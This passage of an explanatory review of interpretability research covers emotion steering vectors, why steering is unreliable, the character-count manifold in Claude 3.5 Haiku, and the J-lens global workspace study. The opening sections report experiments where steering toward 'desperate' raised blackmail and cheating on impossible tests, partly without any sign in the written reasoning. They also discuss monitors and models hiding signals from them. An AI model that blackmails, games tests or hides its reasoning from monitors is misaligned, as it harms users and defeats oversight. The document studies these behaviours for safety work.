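| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm", or away from "desperate" | 0% |

The researchers used the early version because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass impossible tests. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers moved from steering against "desperate" to steering towards it. In one case, steering towards "desperate" led the model to cheat although its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so a reader would have missed the influence.

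Steering with these vectors also has side effects. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail but made the model more likely to agree with users' delusions, and steering away from "calm" made the model harsh. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced blackmail, but only because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead.

The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a user's or a fictional character's, so they are not specific to Claude's own character. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state that belonged to one character but did not find a convincing one. They also stress that the results do not show that the model feels anything.

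The emotion vectors and the Assistant axis explain a disposition across many situations. For example, "desperation makes cheating more likely" applies to both blackmail and impossible coding tasks, whereas a circuit for one task would explain only that task. But this explanation does not cover how the model recognizes that a situation is desperate, or which later steps lead from desperation to a threat. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations and circuits probably contribute to blackmail, and they did not try to identify them all. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, compares the work to psychiatric monitoring.

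### Why steering is unreliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

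Steering worked best when the differences between paired activations all pointed in similar directions. In the three-number example, the differences (3, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) point in similar directions. If they were (3, −1, 0) and (−1, 3, 0), their average would be (1, 1, 0), which resembles neither. Braun concluded in a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that one straight direction is often too simple a description of a behaviour. Braun and colleagues tested only one older model, but other work has found similar problems. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes 30–90% of failures, depending on the type of task, to prompts for which the model did not seem to represent the concept at all. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering a model's personality had no observable effect once the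 prompt gave it a character to play.

Even successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Suppose the later layers ignore the third number in an activation. Adding (2, −1, 0) and adding (2, −1, 5) would then change the model's answers in the same way, although the two directions are quite different. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, for small changes, such alternatives exist whenever the later layers ignore some direction.

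Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They found two sentiment vectors for Llama that pointed in partly opposite directions, about 123 degrees apart, but produced answers with similar sentiment scores. Both vectors may steer sentiment equally well, but the scores would also be similar if neither had much effect.

### The dispute over what to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether these weaknesses justify a return to studying detailed mechanisms. Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop representation engineering, and Laura Hiscott argue that they don't in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists study pressure and temperature without tracking every molecule, and they argue that AI researchers should likewise start with a model's high-level representations. A large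 model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress them into an explanation short enough to understand.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite results from mechanistic research. One team spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the parts it identified explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. Models also often behave much as before when researchers remove an entire layer, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as a sign that organisation matters more than individual parts.

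The criticism of the track record is fair, but the argument from compression also applies to the critics' own approach. A persona vector is a far shorter summary of a model than a circuit, so it leaves out more. The argument from removing layers is also weak, because a system with backup parts can still have a mechanism.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the search for detailed mechanisms in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His main argument is that two explanations can predict the same behaviour. An honest model and one pretending to be honest may give identical answers, and knowing the mechanism would make it easier to tell them apart. He also expects safety methods to have fewer unexpected failures on future models if researchers know why the methods work.

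Gao believes progress is measurable. The circuit researchers found for one simple behaviour in 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in small models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

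Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock algorithm, and colleagues take a third position, called pragmatic interpretability, which favours whatever method proves useful for the problem at hand. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, which seems impossible. The commenter asks how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable. Another commenter replies that pragmatic methods may stop working if developers train models against them, because training could teach a model to hide the signal. Understanding the cause might let developers correct the problem itself.

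The three positions disagree more about what would count as success than about which experiments to run. The Assistant axis is already useful for reducing harmful answers, even without an explanation of how it works. A direction labelled "honesty" is much weaker evidence about whether a well-behaved model is only pretending, because the label is based on examples of dishonesty that researchers already knew how to produce.

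### Regular patterns and rare failures

Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with meteorology and psychology works well for finding general patterns, which neuroscientists mostly look for too. Mante and colleagues averaged each neuron's response over many trials, which removes anything unusual that happened on only one. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how monkeys normally make the decision. One unexplained look at the wrong target in 10,000 trials would not have undermined their explanation.

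Anyone who has to vouch for an AI model before its release needs to know about such exceptions. If the model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 test conversations won't reveal it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million conversations without a single failure. A blackmail rate of 0% after steering is encouraging, but it can't rule out rare blackmail. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that compressed explanations leave out the unusual cases in which risks often arise.

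Directions can help with rare behaviour because a developer can read them during every conversation and does not have to catch the failure in advance. But a monitor that reads them has to be extremely accurate. If it had the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues reported and checked a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, it would catch about 98 of those but also raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. The monitor could still help developers choose which conversations to examine more closely.

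A direction could also fail on the cases that matter, since researchers find directions from common examples and a rare failure may involve different activity. Researchers who know a network's mechanism can sometimes predict such cases. For example, the formula for the pizza algorithm shows which sums a network with one circle will get wrong, even if nobody has tested them. But that network only adds, and nobody has a similarly detailed explanation of when Claude will resort to blackmail.

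## Counting characters: explanation by the shape of a representation

A single direction works well for representing a trait that a model shows more or less strongly. But models must also track quantities with many exact values, such as the number of characters on the current line of a document. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, does this, and found that the simplest explanation was the shape that the model's activations form as the count rises.

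### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such text, a model has to start a new line when the next word will not fit. People can see where the line ends, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths. It has to work out the maximum width from earlier lines, count the characters on the current line, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

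In one prompt, the lines were up to 50 characters wide and the current line had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so Haiku started a new line. In a matching prompt the next word was "tin", which brought the line to 46, and Haiku wrote it. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku was breaking it in the right places with high probability. It did this without being asked to count, and later research found that the count does not become a concept a model can report unless a prompt asks for it.

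### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions, with neighbouring counts next to each other. Researchers call such a curve or curved surface a manifold. The count alone is enough to specify a position on this curve, even though the curve bends through six dimensions.

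A linear probe had already predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this result does not by itself show that Haiku represents the count as a single direction.

A straight line would be a poor way to store the count. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise, so the activation for 150 would have to be far larger than the activation for 1. Using a separate direction for every count would take 150 dimensions and make 41 as different from 42 as from 120, so a small error would be as bad as a large one.

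A curve avoids both problems. Suppose a model places 150 counts once round a circle of radius 1, as the clock algorithm does with numbers. Neighbouring counts are then 0.04 apart. Now suppose the model adds a second circle of the same size, in two new dimensions, and the counts go round it five times. Neighbouring counts are now 0.21 apart, and every count is still within 1.5 of the centre. On a straight line with the same spacing, the count of 150 would be 32 from the origin.

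The second circle makes the curve ripple, so a count's activation can be more similar to that of a distant count than to that of a closer one. In this example, counts 15 apart have a similarity of −0.10, but counts 30 apart have a similarity of 0.65, where 1 means that two activations point the same way. Haiku's real curve shows a weaker form of this effect, and Gurnee and colleagues showed that it naturally results from fitting many distinguishable points into a few dimensions.

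### Detecting the end of the line

Haiku represents the width of a line on a similar curve, in the activations of the newline token that ended the line. To detect the end of the current line, attention heads compare a position on one curve with a position on the other.

How much a head copies from an earlier token depends on a score. The head's weights transform the activations of the current token and the earlier one, and the score is the dot product of the results. In the heads that detect the boundary, the weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

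Suppose that both curves are plain circles and each character takes up 6 degrees. A width of 40 is then at 240 degrees and a count of 36 is at 216. If a head rotates the counts by 24 degrees, 36 lands exactly on 40:

| Count, on a line 40 wide | Characters left | Score without rotation | Score with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 28 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
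| **36** | **4** | **0.91** | **1.00** |
| 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The score now peaks when four characters are left, and the head copies most from the newline token at that point. The same rotation works for other widths, since a count of 46 on a line of 50 also scores 1. If the two numbers were represented along straight lines, the score could only be their product. A count of 36 would then score 36 × 40 = 1,440 on a line of 40 but 36 × 50 = 1,800 on a line of 50, even though the end of the longer line is further away.

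In Haiku itself, Gurnee and colleagues found that the best-matching counts and widths had a similarity of only about 0.25 before a boundary head's weights acted on them. Afterwards the similarity was close to 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

One head is not enough to tell how many characters are left. In the table, counts of 32 and 40 have the same score, so the head can't distinguish eight remaining characters from none. A second head that rotated the counts by eight characters would give 32 a score of 1 and 40 a score of 0.67. Haiku has several boundary heads with different rotations, and their combined output gives a distinct position for each number of characters left.

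When a line has four characters left, the longest word that fits after a space has three letters. In the model's late layers, the space left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the combinations that fit from those that don't. On real text, a classifier using such a boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

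The count also comes from several heads. Each makes a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens since the last newline by about four, the average length of a token in characters, and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. The output of each head in the first layer is almost a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five of these heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

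### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading directions of the space that contains it. This greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a newline but had little effect on other tokens. In the "aluminum" prompt, they then replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line. Editing its estimate of the characters left had a similar effect.

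They also used what they knew about the heads to make a "visual illusion". Some of the counting heads normally copy from the previous newline, but in records of changes to computer code they copy from the marker "@@". The researchers inserted this marker into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then copied partly from the marker, which disrupted the prediction of a newline. Before the change, the newline had a probability of 0.79. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. The illusion is good evidence for the account because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an error.

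The account doesn't explain how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. It also may not apply to every model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts newlines.

### Many features or one curve

Before finding the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried probes and swaps, but they did not know to separate the width from the count, or that the width would appear only at newline tokens. They made progress with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features.

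Ten of the features tracked the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At 50 characters both were active, and their relative strengths indicated where the count lay within that overlap. Together, the ten features closely reproduced all 150 average activations. The features resemble place cells, which are neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

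The ten features and the curve describe the same activity, so the interventions can't show which description is better, but the two are useful for different predictions. Researchers can use the features to predict which parts of the model will be active on a particular prompt, and can find them without knowing what the model is tracking. From the curve, they can predict that one rotation will work at every width and that the representations of distant counts will faintly resemble each other. After finding one boundary head, the researchers also correctly predicted from the geometry that there would be others.

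The curve is much simpler to reason about than the features. If ten features represent the count and ten represent the width, a full description of how they interact has 100 pairs, while the geometric description has one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the difference a "complexity tax". Avoiding it requires knowing which quantity the curve represents, which is easy for a character count and much harder for something like desperation. To explain the choice of the next word, the researchers relied on features alone.

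### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, argued in 2026 that curved representations are common. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and curved surfaces for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. They then asked how sparse autoencoders represent such shapes, and distinguished three possibilities:

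- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features acts as a set of coordinates for the whole shape.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own small piece.
- In dilution, many features cover overlapping pieces of different sizes.

They found dilution in Llama's features for years, where some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve with a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one about extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model represents temperature on a scale.

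Sometimes the labels don't help. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". None of the labels of the features that make up this curve is about rhyme; they include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and the names of parties in legal opinions.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the temperature and colour shapes and revealed a new one for how uncertain scientific measurements are. They regard the method as an unreliable workaround because many features respond to more than one thing. Goodfire has since introduced block-sparse featurizers, which look for multidimensional shapes from the start.

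Knowing the curve also lets researchers predict when steering will fail. In Llama, the representations of the days of the week lie around a circle. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Friday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from every day. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, steering along the straight line made the model predict tokens that weren't days, while steering around the circle moved its answer through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Some failures of steering vectors for character traits may have the same cause, although nobody has shown that the representations of those traits lie on curves.

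### The torus in grid-cell activity

Neuroscientists had already found a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in the activity of grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places. *Hexagons all the way down* explains that cells in one module, or group, share the same spacing and orientation and differ only in where their grids are centred. When a rat walks one full spacing in one direction of the grid, the whole module therefore returns to its earlier pattern of activity. The same happens in a second direction, so the patterns form a surface that loops back on itself in two directions.

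In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues looked for this torus in six modules from three rats. They treated the activity at each moment as a point, surrounded every point with a ball and gradually enlarged the balls until they merged. As the balls grow, points on a torus produce a recognisable set of holes: two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. In all six modules, these holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

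The torus stayed the same when the rats moved from an open box to a track shaped like a wagon wheel, even though the track distorted the grids of individual cells. An animal's position alone does not obviously explain the torus, since a flat floor does not loop back on itself.

Recordings during sleep gave the strongest evidence about the cause. A sleeping rat is not moving through the box, so its senses give it no information about a changing position. Gardner and colleagues still found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, and the cells kept much the same places on it. Of the two modules without a torus in slow-wave sleep, one showed it when the researchers analysed only the cells that fire in bursts. The other had only 72 cells, which may have been too few.

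The torus persisted during sleep, which suggests that connections among the grid cells maintain it, as in a two-dimensional version of a line attractor. If grid cells got their pattern only from their inputs, the torus should have changed during sleep, as the activity of place cells does. Gardner and colleagues do not rule out that inputs also contribute. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later reported the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still.

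### Shapes that come from the data or the analysis

A shape in a network's activity may reflect the data the network learned from and reveal little about what the network does. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this regularity is enough to arrange the months in a circle in word embeddings, which are simple models that learn a list of numbers for each word based on which words occur together. The circle still appeared when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

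Word embeddings also arrange the months in a circle but do no calendar arithmetic, so the circle is not evidence that a language model does arithmetic by moving around it. This objection is weaker for the character count, which Haiku has to calculate because it isn't written in the text. But it applies to the ripples in the curve that represents the count. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points that attracted their neighbours and repelled the rest, and found similar ripples, so ripples alone are little evidence of how a model uses a curve.

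The analysis can also create or exaggerate a shape. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that methods for reducing the number of dimensions pick out particular statistical properties, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, re-examined Gardner and colleagues' recordings with a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no test. One module that had passed the original test scored 0.60 for its loops but 0.34 for its cavity.

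They then shifted the recorded spikes in time by small random amounts. Shifts of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but hardly affected the grid patterns of the single cells, which suggested that the torus depends on rhythms in the cells' firing. Simulated cells with no connections between them produced a torus much like the real one once the researchers added such rhythms. A torus in a waking animal is therefore weak evidence that grid cells are connected as an attractor. The sleep recordings are harder to explain this way, because the simulated cells fired according to the animal's position, which doesn't change during sleep.

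### When a model does not compute with the shape

A model may represent something in a shape that seems to suit a computation, yet not use that shape to do the computation. Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It combines the month and the number at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the steering results for weekdays, since a circle can affect which day the model names even if the model did the sum elsewhere.

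Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the waves that Llama uses for addition as circles. Each circle has its own divisor, and a number's position on the circle gives its remainder after division by that divisor. For 17, the remainders are 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5 and 7 on the circle for 10. Changing the positions on these circles changed the month that Llama named, but only when the researchers made the circles about ten times their natural size. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that other activity also contributes to the answer.

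The evidence about Haiku is stronger on this point because Gurnee and colleagues found the rotation in the weights of the boundary heads. This let them identify the operation that acts on the curve, as well as show that the curve exists and affects the output.

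## Reportable concepts in Claude and the global workspace theory of the brain

Claude can use a character count to break lines without representing the count in a form it could report. People also rely on information they cannot describe, such as the signals that keep them balanced while walking. Global workspace theory is an influential explanation of how some of the brain's information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude has something similar.

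### What the theory says

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation on tasks such as recognising faces or parsing sentences. People are unaware of most of this work. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. Someone who notices a dog can name it, remember it or cross the road to avoid it, because the systems for speech, memory and movement have all received the same information.

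The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the brain's workspace is a network of neurons with long connections, which are most common in regions such as the prefrontal cortex. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of this workspace. The first is ignition. About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, activity suddenly grows, spreads across many regions and lasts, while activity from a weaker stimulus soon dies away. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't. The second is limited capacity, which explains why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person dressed as a gorilla.

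"Conscious" here means available for reasoning, report and control. Researchers disagree about how this relates to subjective experience, and the experiments on Claude concern only availability.

### Finding the words a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from one property of conscious information, that people can put it into words. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They then tested whether these directions also have the other properties of a global workspace.

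Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses one table of numbers for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer for token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table that gives the change in each entry of h_final,t′ per very small change in each entry of h_ℓ,t. The average runs over pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. The lens then converts an activation h from layer ℓ into a ranked list of words:

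lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h))

J_ℓ replaces all the layers after ℓ. Norm rescales the result, W_U is the model's own table for converting its final residual stream into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The same calculation gives a direction for each token, called its J-lens vector.

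The averaging matters because a direction can have a large effect in one context for reasons that apply nowhere else. Suppose a small push along direction A changes the score for "spider" by +2, +3 and +4 in three contexts, while a push along direction B changes it by +9, −5 and −4. A researcher who looked only at the first context would choose B. But A's average effect is 3 and B's is 0, so the lens picks out A, which raises the score in every context.

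Two older tools also translate activations into words. The logit lens applies W_U directly to an earlier layer, as if every layer stored information in the same way. The tuned lens learns a table that predicts the model's final output, and it tends to skip the unspoken steps of a problem and show the answer. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the research, explains why in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Fitting a table to predict the output captures everything that usually goes with a concept, including what later layers will work out from it. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small push, which does not set off that later work, so it mostly shows what the activation already contains.

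Claude has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its residual stream, so combining enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with positive weights, where k is usually no more than 25. Any activation then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

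### Swapping an unspoken concept

The researchers tested whether Claude uses these vectors by swapping one concept for another in its activations. Suppose an activation is (5, 1, 7), the J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). The activation contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Swapping the two amounts gives (1, 5, 7) and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

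The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

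The vector for "spider" might have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap could have changed the answer without affecting the reasoning. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the layers where each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that Claude used the concept before it had the answer. Nanda finds this convincing. But when he and two collaborators repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. For those prompts, the model may have combined a general sense of "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying France.

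Other examples are harder to explain in this way. When Claude was about to complete a couplet with "coming fight", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 in order, then the answer, 49.

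### How much of a concept is in the J-space

These swaps show that J-lens vectors affect Claude's answers, but other directions for the same concepts might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found directions for concepts without using the lens. In one experiment, they recorded Claude's activity after the request "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped its choice for another.

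For two-step questions, each unspoken concept was found by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space part accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among Claude's five likeliest reports | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
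| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so the method partly guarantees the results for reports. The two-step results are more informative, because the method does not select a "spider" vector for its effect on the model's answer about the number of legs.

In the report experiment, the researchers scaled every change to the same size. The J-space part, with 6.5% of the variance, is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole concept, so the 59% shows how effective its direction is, not how much it contributes at its natural strength. The last row is better evidence that the J-space matters. The remainder lost almost all its effect when it could no longer change the J-space, so most of its influence had passed through there.

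### One concept in many questions

A workspace should make one piece of information available for many purposes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in different questions. After they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. If Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap should not have changed all three answers.

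The researchers then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four examples and four questions in each category. The four examples in a category make 12 ordered pairs, so the 16 questions gave 192 trials. The swap put the expected answer first in 76 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength. A random change would almost never produce the expected capital or language, so the effect is real, but even the stronger swap failed in almost half the trials.

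Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words swapped least reliably. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match any single token.

### Tasks that do not need the J-space

If the comparison with the brain is right, much of what Claude does should bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight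 passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its appearance did not show whether Claude was using it.

The character count gave a different pattern. The researchers set three tasks on the same passage, then changed every number in the forties to the matching one in the sixties:

| Task | Places where the lens showed numbers | Normal response | Response after the swap |
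|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break in about the right place | Unchanged |
| Give the number of characters | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | F | S |

Claude must have had information about the count in the first task, since it broke the line correctly. Across eleven passages, however, the swap reliably changed the answers to the two questions but not the line breaks. The line-breaking experiments on Haiku 3.5 had found such information on a curve, and changing it there moved the line breaks. Claude therefore seems to put the count into a second, reportable form only when a task requires it.

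Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was already likely to say next, and tested the effect on fourteen tasks. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgments of grammar and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell close to zero with the heaviest removal. Summaries, translations, sonnets and answers to trivia questions fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.

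In most of the unaffected tasks the model chooses or copies an answer, while in most of the affected ones it has to produce one. The removal might therefore have harmed open-ended writing more than reasoning. But Claude did much better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, which counts against this explanation because writing out the working requires more text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced those that Claude would otherwise have held in the J-space.

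A bigger difficulty is deciding in advance which tasks are automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. But the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so no experiment could test it. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arithmetic task in which Llama-3.1-8B either adopted a value it had been shown or did not. Swapping the J-space part between the two kinds of run left the acceptance rate at 45.0–46.7%, compared with a normal rate of 46.7%. Swapping the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping everything. This held whether the J-space part contained 5 J-lens vectors or 200. The decision to accept a value therefore did not depend on the J-space, even though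 it looks more like flexible reasoning than routine processing. Llama is much smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not apply to Claude.

### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-space as an incomplete approximation of Claude's real workspace. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection", a hidden attempt to manipulate a model, appears as two separate words. The researchers developed extensions for phrases but expect that better ones are possible. The lens also gives an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how Claude relates them. Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

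In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows almost nothing meaningful. Claude might not have formed reportable concepts by then, or it might store them in a way the lens can't read. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token, so the workspace seems to lie between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues found the later boundary by examining the data, without a clear definition of what separates a workspace concept from a word the model is about to say. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

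Some of the J-space's properties may follow from how the lens works. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that the strength with which the averaged table responds to a direction is a product of three numbers:

response = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first, a, is the average size of the effect. The other two range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). In the "spider" example, A's effects have an average size of 3 and always point the same way, so ρ_c is 1. If they are also consistent across tokens, ρ_τ is 1 and the response is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. B's effects have an average size of 6, but they cancel out, so ρ_c is 0 and the response is 0.

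The lens therefore tends to select influences that are steady across tokens and contexts, and would do so whether or not the model had a workspace. None of the three numbers depends on how much a direction varies in the model's normal activity, and Ostrow and colleagues proved that a selected direction can explain any share of the variance. The small share that Gurnee and colleagues found is therefore not by itself evidence of a workspace. This does not undermine the swaps, which test what happens when the directions change. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the lens finds a global workspace.

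*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) suggests that averaging over all positions is also wasteful. An activation mostly affects nearby tokens and a few positions. The lens worked significantly better when it used only the most influential 10–20% of positions.

### Tests on other models

Other researchers can repeat the method without much data. Nanda and his collaborators reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens made from only 25 prompts. They also found that after ambiguous text, such as a line of poetry that could have been ordinary prose, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. This result is preliminary, but it suggests that the lens can sometimes show the task a model is working on as well as the concepts it is using.

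Swaps in smaller models can work at only a few layers, or fail entirely. *MicroLens* (2026) describes tests in which Gemma-3-4B had to give the opposite of a word. Replacing "undue" with "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At earlier layers, the lens could not detect the words. From layer 21, later tokens already carried the information, so changing the original word had no effect. For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap failed at every layer because the lens first detected "comfortable" after the information had passed to later tokens.

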